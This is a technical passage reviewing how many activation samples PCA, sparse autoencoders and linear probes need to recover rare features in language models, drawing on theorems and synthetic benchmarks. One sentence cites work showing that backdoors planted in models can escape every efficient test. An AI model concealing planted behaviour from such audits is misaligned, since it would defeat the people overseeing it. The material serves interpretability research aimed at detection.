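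The fourth-order result also suggests roughly when a rare feature is easier to find without PCA. In the theorem, signal strength enters through nκ²/d², where κ is the excess kurtosis along the hidden direction. A rare feature has κ ≈ pa⁴. If the same scaling applied, a fourth-order method would need on the order of d²/(p²a⁸) tokens, compared with d/(p²a⁴) for PCA. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem assumes a distribution symmetric around zero, whereas a rare feature shifts activations to one side only.

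The first number is smaller than the second when a⁴ exceeds d, which means a > 8 in 4,096 dimensions. At a = 8, the shared part of a pair, a², also equals the typical background value of 64, so two different arguments give the same boundary. A rare feature is easier to find by non-Gaussian methods only if it is also strong when it occurs.

### What is possible and what is feasible

The range between d and d² samples is an example of a statistical–computational gap, a range of sample sizes or signal strengths in which the data contain enough information but no known fast algorithm can extract it. The best-studied case is sparse PCA, where the hidden direction has only k nonzero coordinates out of d.

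Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, review what is possible when the spike is too weak for ordinary PCA. An exhaustive search, which checks every set of k coordinates for an unusually variable direction, succeeds for k up to the order of d/log d, or about 490 in 4,096 dimensions ignoring constants. But even k = 100 requires checking more than 10²⁰⁰ sets.

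Fast methods handle only sparser directions. The simplest, diagonal thresholding, keeps the coordinates with the largest sample variances and runs PCA on those. Covariance thresholding sets the small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero before running PCA, and works for k up to the order of √d, or 64 in this example. According to Dumitriu and colleagues, no known polynomial-time algorithm does better. Some algorithms handle larger k by running longer, but in most of the gap their running time is far beyond polynomial.

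The main evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of d points in which each pair is linked with probability one half, and then k chosen points are all linked to one another. Exhaustive search can detect the planted group once k exceeds about 2·log₂d, which is 24 for 4,096 points. The best known fast algorithms need k of the order of √d, which is 64, and attempts to improve on this have failed since the 1990s. Researchers have shown that a fast algorithm for sparse PCA inside the gap would also solve hard cases of planted clique, although this does not prove that either problem is hard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses hardness assumptions of this kind to prove that planted behaviour in certain models can escape every efficient test.

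A rare feature in a language model is sparse across tokens because it is present on few of them, although it probably involves a large share of the coordinates. Swapping the rows and columns of the activation table, so that tokens take the place of coordinates, turns the search for a rare feature into sparse PCA with pn nonzero coordinates. Covariance thresholding then amounts to comparing tokens in pairs.

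The swap also shows how large the gap can be. PCA needs 41 million tokens to find the feature with p = 10⁻⁴ and a = 10, but by a rough calculation, 400,000 tokens contain enough information to find it. They include about 40 occurrences, and the sum of those 40 activations is longer than the sum of any 40 background activations. However, finding them by checking every set of 40 tokens would mean comparing about 10¹⁷⁶ sums. It is unclear how close a fast method could come to 400,000 tokens for this feature, because the theorems describe limits for large d and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

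### SAEs with unlimited data

An SAE has to find thousands of features at once by gradient descent on a reconstruction loss. Most theorems about this use the same idealised model, in which every activation is a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative coefficients and there is no background noise.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that the true feature directions minimise an SAE's expected loss if the features that share dimensions form regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs or triangles. They assumed that the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and has no sparsity penalty. They also assumed that each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others.

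But the latents can still take the wrong values. In one of their examples, two features lie in opposite directions and have values of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel in the activation, and the corresponding latents come out at 0.2 and 0. As S approaches 1, this problem disappears because an input almost never contains two features. The latents then recover the exact values, and if there are as many latents as features, the true directions are the only optimum. In this limit, it is enough that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Real activations are probably far from this extreme, since SAEs trained on language models commonly allow dozens of active latents per token.

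The theorem uses the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. Under this assumption, rarer features are easier to recover because they overlap less. In practice, they are harder to recover because a finite sample contains few examples of them, which the theorem does not account for.

Even with unlimited data, training may not find the true features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow different weights for encoding and decoding. They show that when features are very sparse, the expected loss is close to a weighted sum of the errors on the individual features. Their bound on the difference is informative only if firing rates are well below one divided by the number of features. Each feature's error is weighted by the probability that the feature occurs alone times its mean squared value when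 present. For a rare feature that usually occurs alone, this weight is about pa², practically the same as β.

Tang and colleagues then describe two problems. Identification can fail if there are more latents than features, because some solutions then bring this approximate loss to zero although none of their latents matches a feature. Training can also stall at spurious partial minima, where the loss is not at its lowest but changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce it, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. In their simplest example, one latent responds to both of two features and outputs their average, while a second latent never responds. They prove that such a point exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents in which some latent gets at least two. The theorem does not establish how often training stalls at these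 points, but more data would not remove them because they are properties of the expected loss.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether separate training runs agree, which can be checked on a real network. They prove that, in the limit of infinite data, two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign, under several conditions. Both must reconstruct almost every input with a small error. Within each dictionary, the latents active on any two inputs must have nearly orthogonal directions, and the latents must occur in varied combinations and with varied values. They also construct a dictionary for which two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, which proves that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the latents.

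Their positive result gives no information about missed features. An SAE that lacks a strong rare feature has a large error on the tokens that contain it, which violates the first condition even if the average error is small.

### Which features fit into a limited dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow for missing features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a large true dictionary, in which small sets of directions are far from linearly dependent. If all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied values, this dictionary is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that reproduces all the activations must use at least twice as many entries for at least one input.

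Their second theorem concerns an SAE with room for only m features. Let T(m) be the sum of the firing rates of all features except the m most frequent. Suppose that no feature always occurs together with another, that the features' values are well spread out, and that the SAE allows K active latents and reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it recovers every feature whose firing rate p satisfies

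p ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C depends on the desired accuracy but not on m. The theorem does not specify its value.

The loss is compared with T(m) because a dictionary of the m most frequent features makes errors only on inputs that contain one of the others, so the best possible loss is at most proportional to T(m). An SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of this could make all of its errors on tokens with one particular feature, if those tokens are rare enough.

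A feature that occurs on one token in ten thousand can easily fail this condition. If the SAE has no room for a thousand other features that each occur on one token in a million, T(m) is 0.001, and the theorem does not guarantee the more frequent feature's recovery even with C = 1. If firing rates fall off as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers about √m features, or about 360 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, the largest that Peng and colleagues trained. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of features than the theorem guarantees, and they consider the bound loose. An SAE may therefore still recover a feature that fails the condition.

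This theorem also uses the expected loss, and the number of tokens does not appear in it. Dictionary size limits the SAE. A larger dictionary lowers T(m), but more text from the same source does not change it.

### Training on a finite sample

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, analyse both a finite dataset and a training algorithm. They first prove that the dataset approximately determines the feature directions, up to order, scale and the splitting of one feature into several. This requires that each token contains only a few features, that the coefficients are not too small, and that the directions are nearly orthogonal. Any two features may also share only a small fraction of the tokens on which either occurs, well below 1/√F, where F is the number of features. The dataset must contain at least F tokens.

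Their second theorem is about a simplified SAE that starts from random latents. Each latent has a fixed negative bias, which keeps it almost inactive unless an activation projects strongly onto it, and the latents do not influence one another. At each step, a latent moves towards a weighted sum of the activations, with the largest weights on those that excite it most. If it starts closer to one feature than to the others, the tokens with that feature pull it closer. With enough latents, every feature has one that starts close enough. Chen and colleagues proved that for random Gaussian feature directions, and under further conditions on the bias and the coefficients, this procedure recovers all the features within a constant number of steps, with the cosine between each feature and its latent tending to 1. The required number of latents grows exponentially as the features' coefficients shrink.

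If a latent instead starts at an activation that contains the feature, its first step weights the other tokens by their inner product with that activation, which is essentially the pairwise comparison. This may be one reason it helps to restart unused latents in the direction of poorly reconstructed inputs, as is commonly done.

The theorem requires each feature's firing rate to be within a polylogarithmic factor (some fixed power of log F) of the highest rate. All the features can therefore be rare, for example if each of 100,000 features occurs on a few tokens in 100,000. But the theorem does not cover features that are far rarer than the rest, which are the usual concern in a search for unusual behaviour.

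The analysis also suggests how to tune an SAE for rare features. A latent best learns features that fire somewhat less often than it does. To learn a feature that occurs on a fraction f of tokens, the latent should be active on a fraction between f and roughly √f. For a feature that occurs on one token in ten thousand, this range is 0.01% to 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the latents into groups with different target rates in the version of the algorithm for real models.

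These conditions imply a minimum number of examples, although the theorem does not present it that way. If a feature shares even one token with another feature, the limit on shared tokens requires it to occur on far more than √F tokens. With F = 100,000 features, that means far more than 316 occurrences, which takes over three million tokens if the feature fires on one token in ten thousand. The proof needs this condition to control the overlap between features. The data have no background, so sampling noise does not contribute to the requirement, and recovery may well be possible with fewer examples.

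None of these theorems gives the number of tokens at which a realistic SAE starts to recover a rare feature. The results of Cui, Tang, Nelson, Peng and their colleagues assume unlimited data, and the result of Chen and colleagues assumes noiseless data and similar firing rates. If an SAE has no latent for some feature, nobody can yet calculate from p, a, d and n whether the sample was too small. PCA's threshold can't be used instead, because an SAE with too few latents may omit a feature that PCA would detect and, by the pairwise calculation, an SAE may recover a strong rare feature from a small fraction of the sample that PCA needs.

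## How labels change the limit: linear probes

Without labels, finding the feature with p = 10⁻⁴ and a = 10 requires searching for the few tokens that have it. Labels identify those tokens, so we can estimate the direction by averaging. The accuracy then depends on how many tokens are labeled, not on how rare they are.

### Averaging a few positives

Take a background with variance 1 in every direction, and assume that its mean is known, since tokens without the feature are plentiful. Average the activations of m labelled positives (tokens that have the feature) and subtract the background mean. The result is the shift ax plus noise with variance 1/m in each of the d directions, so the noise has a squared length of about d/m. The overlap between this difference of means and the true direction is therefore about

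a²/(a² + d/m).

With d = 4,096 and a = 10, 41 positives give an overlap of 0.5. PCA needs 4,096 occurrences of the same feature just to reach its threshold, where the overlap is still zero, and twice as many for an overlap of 0.5. An overlap of 0.9 takes 369 positives with labels and about 41,000 without. (Numbers in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.)

Labels help less when the feature is weak. At a = 1, the same 41 positives give an overlap of 0.01, and reaching 0.5 takes 4,096 positives.

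The formula has no threshold, because every additional positive example improves the estimate a little. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, compared learning with and without labels when half the samples shift one way along a hidden direction and half the other way. If every sample has a label, averaging is optimal for classifying new samples, and in the notation used here its overlap is β/(β + γ), which is above zero for any β. Without labels, learning fails at or below PCA's threshold. If only some samples have labels, the unlabeled ones help little below that threshold, even with the best possible method.

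With labels, detection takes fewer examples than recovery, whereas in spiked models the two typically become possible together. Detection only requires the difference of means between the labelled tokens and the background to be longer than noise would make it. The squared length of the noise fluctuates by about √(2d)/m, so at a = 1 about 270 positives give a result of three standard deviations. With that many positives the overlap is 0.06, so an analyst could be confident that the activations reflect the property and still know almost nothing about the direction.

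### From overlap to AUC

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. If the estimated direction has overlap q with the true one, it separates the two groups by a√q background standard deviations, and

AUC = Φ(a√(q/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For d = 4,096 this gives:

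| Strength a | Labelled positives | Overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.50 | above 0.999999 |
| 1 | 41 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 0.76 |

The AUC is a poor guide to how well the probe has recovered the direction, because it is close to 1 for a strong feature long before the direction is accurate and stays low for a weak feature even when the direction is exactly right. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a similar probe, which compares an activation's cosine similarity to the mean of the positives with its cosine similarity to the mean of the negatives. The formula agrees with the paper's title if the feature is strong and "reliable" refers to how well the probe ranks examples.

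AUC also does not depend on how rare the feature is. At p = 10⁻⁴, a million tokens contain about 100 positives. With the five-example probe, a cutoff that catches half of them also flags about 490 negative tokens. The 41-example probe can catch 98 of the 100 with fewer than one false alarm on average.

However, the obvious cutoff, halfway between the two sample means, does badly here. Noise pushes the sample mean of the positives further from the background, and new positives do not share that noise. With 41 positives and a = 10, the halfway cutoff misses half of all new positives. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) calculates this bias and gives a correction.

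### Low-variance directions and the covariance

If the feature instead lies along a direction with a background variance of 0.01, like direction B in the two-direction example, a shift of 1 is ten standard deviations along that direction. But the other 4,095 directions still have variance 1, and they dominate the noise in the difference of means. With 41 positives, the overlap is 0.01 and the AUC is 0.53, even though the two groups are almost completely separate along the true direction.

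Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by multiplying the difference of means by C⁻¹, the inverse of the background covariance. This is equivalent to first whitening the activations, which gives the background unit variance in every direction and the shift a length of 10. The same 41 positives now give an AUC above 0.999999. LDA can therefore find a low-variance direction that the difference of means misses.

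For PCA, whitening required a covariance estimated from activations without the feature, but LDA doesn't need this. If δ is the true difference of means, including the positives in the estimate only adds a multiple of δδᵀ to C, which doesn't change the direction of C⁻¹δ.

The LDA direction is best for reading the label, but the feature may move the activation in a different direction. Suppose one coordinate contains the feature plus some fluctuation, and a second coordinate contains only the same fluctuation. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a coordinate that doesn't contain the feature. According to *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), ignoring the correlations between coordinates raises the error rate unless the difference of means is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. In one of the paper's examples, the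 error rate rises from 6.7% to 30.9%.

The price of LDA is that one has to estimate the covariance. Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved in 2004 that LDA becomes no better than guessing as d/n grows without limit. Wang and Jiang worked out what happens when d and n are comparable. For two equally large classes whose means are Δ standard deviations apart after whitening, the error rate tends to

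Φ(−½ · Δ²/√(Δ² + 4γ) · √(1 − γ)).

The 4γ term comes from estimating the means, and the factor √(1 − γ) comes from estimating the covariance. At Δ = 4, a classifier given the true means and covariance has an error rate of 2.3%. With 8,192 samples in 4,096 dimensions, estimating the means raises this to 3.0%, and estimating the covariance as well raises it to 9.1%. With 4,500 samples, estimating both gives an error rate of 29%.

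This loss is largely avoidable when the feature is rare, because unlabelled tokens can be used to estimate the covariance. With 400,000 independent tokens, √(1 − γ) is 0.995, even if only 41 of them have a positive label.

Given few samples, it can be better to ignore the covariance, or to correct for it only partly. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, show that when the background variance is the same in every direction, the plain difference of means always beats LDA, because estimating a covariance that contains no useful information adds error. They also study partial correction, which adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. In simulations with 500 samples in 500 strongly correlated dimensions, LDA did poorly, but a small λ worked well. Their theory assumes that the difference of means is spread randomly over all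 directions, so it describes an average case and not a feature confined to one low-variance direction.

### Fitting the weights

Many probes are logistic regressions, which fit their weights to the labels. If a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly in the training sample, larger weights always fit better, so no finite solution exists. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives exactly when this happens for normally distributed data. If the labels are coin flips, the classes are separable whenever d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, exceeds 1/2. A probe in 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit up to about 8,000 random labels perfectly. If 90% of the random labels are the same, the boundary is at d/n = 0.255, or about 16,000 samples. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider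 family of distributions. Below these sample sizes, perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the activations contain the property.

With more data, a solution exists but can still be poor. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 samples in 800 dimensions, or five samples per dimension. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. In a similar simulation, their standard deviation was 4.75 instead of the 2.66 predicted by textbook formulas. Scaling up all weights by the same factor makes a probe overconfident without changing its direction, but the extra variability does change the direction.

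The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) discusses a special case, two equally large normal classes in a uniform background, for which the best penalty is infinite. The probe then points along the difference of means, which agrees with Dobriban and Wager's result.

Real activations are not so simple. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six language models and six datasets, choosing the ridge penalty by validation accuracy. At the best layer, the ridge probes averaged 86.6% accuracy, about four percentage points more than the difference of means. But when they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data, the difference-of-means direction was more stable on average across layers. The difference of means can also transfer better. *Investigating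 Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested four models on medical text and found little difference between the two methods it compared, difference of means and logistic regression, except on clinical notes, where the difference of means had an AUC 0.07 higher.

In theory, too, a probe can be accurate without finding a good direction. Dobriban and Wager proved that for ridge regression with the best penalty and a fixed signal strength, a covariance that makes prediction easier makes the weights harder to estimate. If many coordinates carry the same information, a probe can predict well from almost any combination of them.

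### Ordinary regression and inert directions

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed that regression probes tend to find directions that predict the target but don't affect the output, and that low variance is the reason.

Their argument starts from the principal components of the activations. Projections on different components are uncorrelated in the sample, so the regression loss splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight on a component with variance σ² is

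w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the sample covariance between the projection and the target, and λ is the ridge penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0.

A component unrelated to the target still has a sample covariance with it of about σσ_f/√n by chance, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Ordinary regression divides this covariance by σ², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), so components with lower variance get larger weights. With 8,000 samples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant component with variance 100 gets a typical weight of 0.001, while one with variance 0.0001 gets 1.1. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to each variance before the division. This barely changes the weight of the high-variance component but cuts the other to 0.00009. Under a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the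 target, so even then the probe does not simply select the direction of greatest variance.

Emneby and colleagues tested ordinary and ridge regression on two networks. One was a transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations, trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model. This model is a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the probe's target, and the correct output is known exactly for any values they take. They used every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling noise.

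The other network was Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The probes predicted the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, standardised to variance 1, from the layer 8 activation on the last token of each person's name. The prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the model's probabilities for the next digit gave an expected decade between 0 and 9.

For comparison, Emneby and colleagues also looked for a direction by its causal effect, using distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In its simplest form, DAS starts with a candidate direction v and two inputs, here two people born in different decades. It replaces the first person's projection on v with the second person's, which is activation patching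 along a single direction. If v carries the birth year the network uses, the output should move to the second person's decade. Gradient descent then adjusts v to bring the output as close to that decade as possible. For variables with several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and replaces several of the rotated coordinates at once.

In the results table, the probe loss is the squared error in predicting the target from the activations. The intervention loss is the squared error of the network's output after a swap or, for probes on the small transformer, after steering to a chosen set of probabilities. The results are for the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

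| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
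| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Ordinary regression predicted the target best in both networks, but swapping or steering along its directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the intervention loss was 13.7 with no intervention, and the ridge probe and DAS roughly halved it.

### Two causes of the same failure

In Llama, sampling noise explains much of the problem. If s is the smallest error that a linear probe could reach with unlimited data, ordinary regression should have a loss of about s(1 − γ) on its training data and s/(1 − γ) on new data. The training loss of 0.067 at γ = 0.512 implies that s is 0.14. For a probe trained on 80% of the people, the formulas then give a loss of 0.050 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. Emneby and colleagues measured 0.05 and 0.38. The ridge probe's loss on new people was 0.28,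 so here a test on new data does show that ordinary regression is worse. But by the same formulas, ordinary regression trained on all 8,000 people would also have a loss of about 0.28 on new people, and the test would no longer show this gap.

The small transformer's probe was causally inert even though there was no sampling noise. When Emneby and colleagues held out some sequences, ordinary regression still predicted them about ten times better than ridge regression. More data can't give the probe a causal effect, because the regression loss doesn't depend on one. The example is somewhat extreme, because more than 90% of the probe's squared weight was on one component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸. The activations came from a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which leaves one direction with no variance beyond rounding error. This component is probably that direction.

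These results give reason not to treat a probe's weights as evidence of low-variance but causally important directions. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on the 100 components to which ordinary regression gave the most weight, to check whether any combination of them had an effect, and found none that did. Those components held 35% of the squared weight, so the search did not cover everything the probe used.

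The ridge direction, which did steer the output, was also far from the top of the variance ranking. Its variance was 3.83, compared with 25,570 for the first principal component, so a reconstruction could omit it completely and lose less than 0.015% of the variance. Emneby and colleagues describe the ridge directions as high-variance, which is fair in comparison with the inert directions, since 3.83 is about 180 times the variance along the ordinary regression direction.

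The experiment also does not rule out important directions with much lower variance, because both of the successful methods disfavour them. At λ/n = 1.25, the ridge penalty cuts the weight on a component with variance 0.01 by a factor of 126, whether or not the network uses that component. DAS has no such penalty, but its swaps move the activation only as far as real inputs differ. It therefore favours directions where a typical swap has a large effect over directions that vary little but to which the network is highly sensitive.

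DAS can also find a misleading direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes two orthogonal directions: an inert one, which varies with the property but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one, which could change the output but does not vary with the property. A swap along the diagonal between them transfers half of the difference in the inert direction to the dormant one. The output then changes as if the network normally used the diagonal to represent the property. Much of the variance along a DAS direction may therefore come from a component with no effect on the output.

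Swaps can carry this risk even when they copy values that occur in real activations, as those in the misleading case do. Emneby and colleagues' argument that their swaps limit the risk by copying such values is therefore not enough. The ridge probes are better evidence, because they came within 26.3° of the DAS direction in Llama even though interventions were used only to choose their penalty. The Llama probes also used the residual stream, the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion.

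Emneby and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Even the best directions gave only partial control over the output, and they tested only one language model. Their theory applies to regression on continuous targets, while most probes are logistic. They also prove only that ordinary regression is prone to picking up irrelevant low-variance directions, not that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses or that those directions have high variance.

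### What labels require

With DAS, as with a probe, researchers can only look for a property that somebody has already named. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the "what-then-where" methods, in which researchers first hypothesise what the network computes and then look for where it does so. DAS requires even more prior knowledge than a probe, because someone has to specify the correct output after each swap.

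The labels also have to isolate the property. If an analyst writes the positive examples specially, those examples may also differ from the negatives in style or topic. Suppose the property shifts the activation by 10 and the style difference shifts it by 5 in an orthogonal direction. The overlap then can't exceed 0.8, however many examples the analyst writes. Only better-matched examples can correct this failure of identification.

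Labelling errors matter more when a property is rare. If an automatic labeller flags every token with the p = 10⁻⁴ feature but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about one flagged token in a hundred has the feature. The average shift then falls from 10 to 0.1, even if the errors are otherwise random. An overlap of 0.5 now requires about 420,000 flagged tokens, which means processing some 41 million tokens, as many as PCA needs to begin detecting the feature without labels.

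## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers usually can't tell when a method misses one. They therefore test methods on activations whose features they chose themselves. Some simulate the activations by adding up known directions. Others train small networks to compute chosen properties of the input, which also lets them check whether a direction affects the output.

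### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, one for each feature. To make an activation, they switched each feature on or off at random, gave the active ones a strength of around 1, and added up their directions. On average 20 features were active, and there was no other noise. In one version, every feature had a 0.00625 probability of being on. In the other, the probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about three in a million up to 0.063, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models.

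They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per input, the true number. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs get more than 20 and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary, whose first few latents must also reconstruct the input on their own. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it, which means an overlap (squared cosine) above 0.64.

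With equal firing rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200.

When the features fired at unequal rates, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If each SAE had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the rarest one recovered would have had a firing rate of about 0.001 for TopK and 0.03 for the others. These thresholds are inferred from the distribution of firing rates, not reported in the paper. They fit Matryoshka less well, because it missed some of the most frequent features and found some of middling frequency. By these estimates, a feature present on one token in ten thousand would be too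 rare for any of the four SAEs to recover.

In the same distribution, features with rates above 0.03 account for a little over half of all feature occurrences, and those with rates above 0.001 account for almost 99%. The 57% of features that even TopK missed therefore contribute only about 1% of the variance together, so an SAE can ignore them with very little increase in reconstruction loss.

TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others but explained no more variance, which is more surprising. This may be partly because an SAE's encoder can't detect the features accurately even if its directions are right. Projecting an activation on a feature's direction gives about 1 when the feature is present, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.46. On a typical input, around 50 absent features therefore have projections above 1 by chance,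 compared with about 10 of the 20 present features. This rough calculation suggests that a dictionary of true directions may not reconstruct activations much better than a dictionary of wrong ones. In that case, no number of samples would be enough to identify the features from reconstruction error.

### More features than latents

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates something closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, and 34 features are active on average. Firing rates follow a power law from 0.4 to 0.0005. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if the more general "dog" is, and features with the same parent exclude one another. Features also have weak random correlations with each other.

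The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on 200 million samples and scored each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged activations that have the feature) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent flags). The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974.

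This comparison leaves out most of the missed features. The SAE's score is an average over latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it, and at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features can't have a latent of their own. The estimated directions are also fairly rough. Shi and colleagues cite a later audit with the same simulator, where the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a typical overlap (squared cosine) was about 0.3 to 0.6.

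It is unclear which architecture is best. When Korznikov and colleagues reran their four SAEs on this benchmark with 20 active latents, TopK again matched the features best, with an average cosine of 0.64, and Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the Matryoshka training to revive latents that had stopped firing, which improved its results.

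To study how overlapping features affect the SAEs, they kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15. By the same geometry, the average is about 0.26 in 256 dimensions and 0.10 in 1,536. As the overlap grew, most SAEs explained less of the variance. The exception was the matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. It explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well.

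This can happen because, by a rough calculation, even a dictionary of random directions unrelated to the features could explain around 90% of the variance, more than any of the trained SAEs did in the version with unequal rates. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the first simulation, the direction closest to an arbitrary activation has a squared cosine with it of about 0.12, so removing that component leaves 88% of the squared length. After 20 such steps, about 8% is left.

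### More samples, more latents or another objective

Neither paper reports the effect of changing only the number of samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed it only together with the number of dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues do not give the number of simulated activations in their first experiment. There is indirect evidence, though, that the number of samples was not the main limit.

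In the version with equal firing rates, TopK found nearly every feature. The other SAEs probably had the same data, and if so, they failed for some reason other than a lack of data. The same applies to features with rates between roughly 0.001 and 0.03 in the version with unequal rates. For the features that TopK also missed, a lack of data could be part of the explanation. At the lowest rate, a feature occurs only about three times in a million samples.

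In SynthSAEBench, even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times in the training data. Probes trained on two million labelled activations, a hundredth of what the SAEs had, detected the features more accurately, so more data of the same kind would probably not help the SAEs much. But the benchmark is an easy test of rare features, because its rarest one is still five times as frequent as a feature that occurs on one token in ten thousand.

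A shortage of latents explains some of the misses in SynthSAEBench, where most features can't have their own latent. The shortage also affects what the existing latents learn, because an SAE with too few latents can lower its squared error by combining correlated features in one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations stronger, the SAEs generally explained more variance while F1 fell slightly. In the simulation with 3,200 features, however, three of the four SAEs failed even though there was a latent for every feature. Neither group tried a larger dictionary on the same simulated data.

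Changing how the SAE selects its latents had by far the largest effect. TopK and BatchTopK both minimise reconstruction error and differ mainly in that TopK applies the limit of 20 to each input, while BatchTopK applies it only on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they call its advantage an artifact of the simplified simulation because it did not appear in their tests on a real model. TopK also came first in their rerun on SynthSAEBench, however, so the advantage is not confined to one simulation.

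### Random directions as a baseline

In a real model, the true features are unknown, so researchers judge an SAE by indirect scores. Such a score is useful only if an SAE that has learned no features does badly on it. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at random values. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, using the 2,304-dimensional activations from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The results here are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

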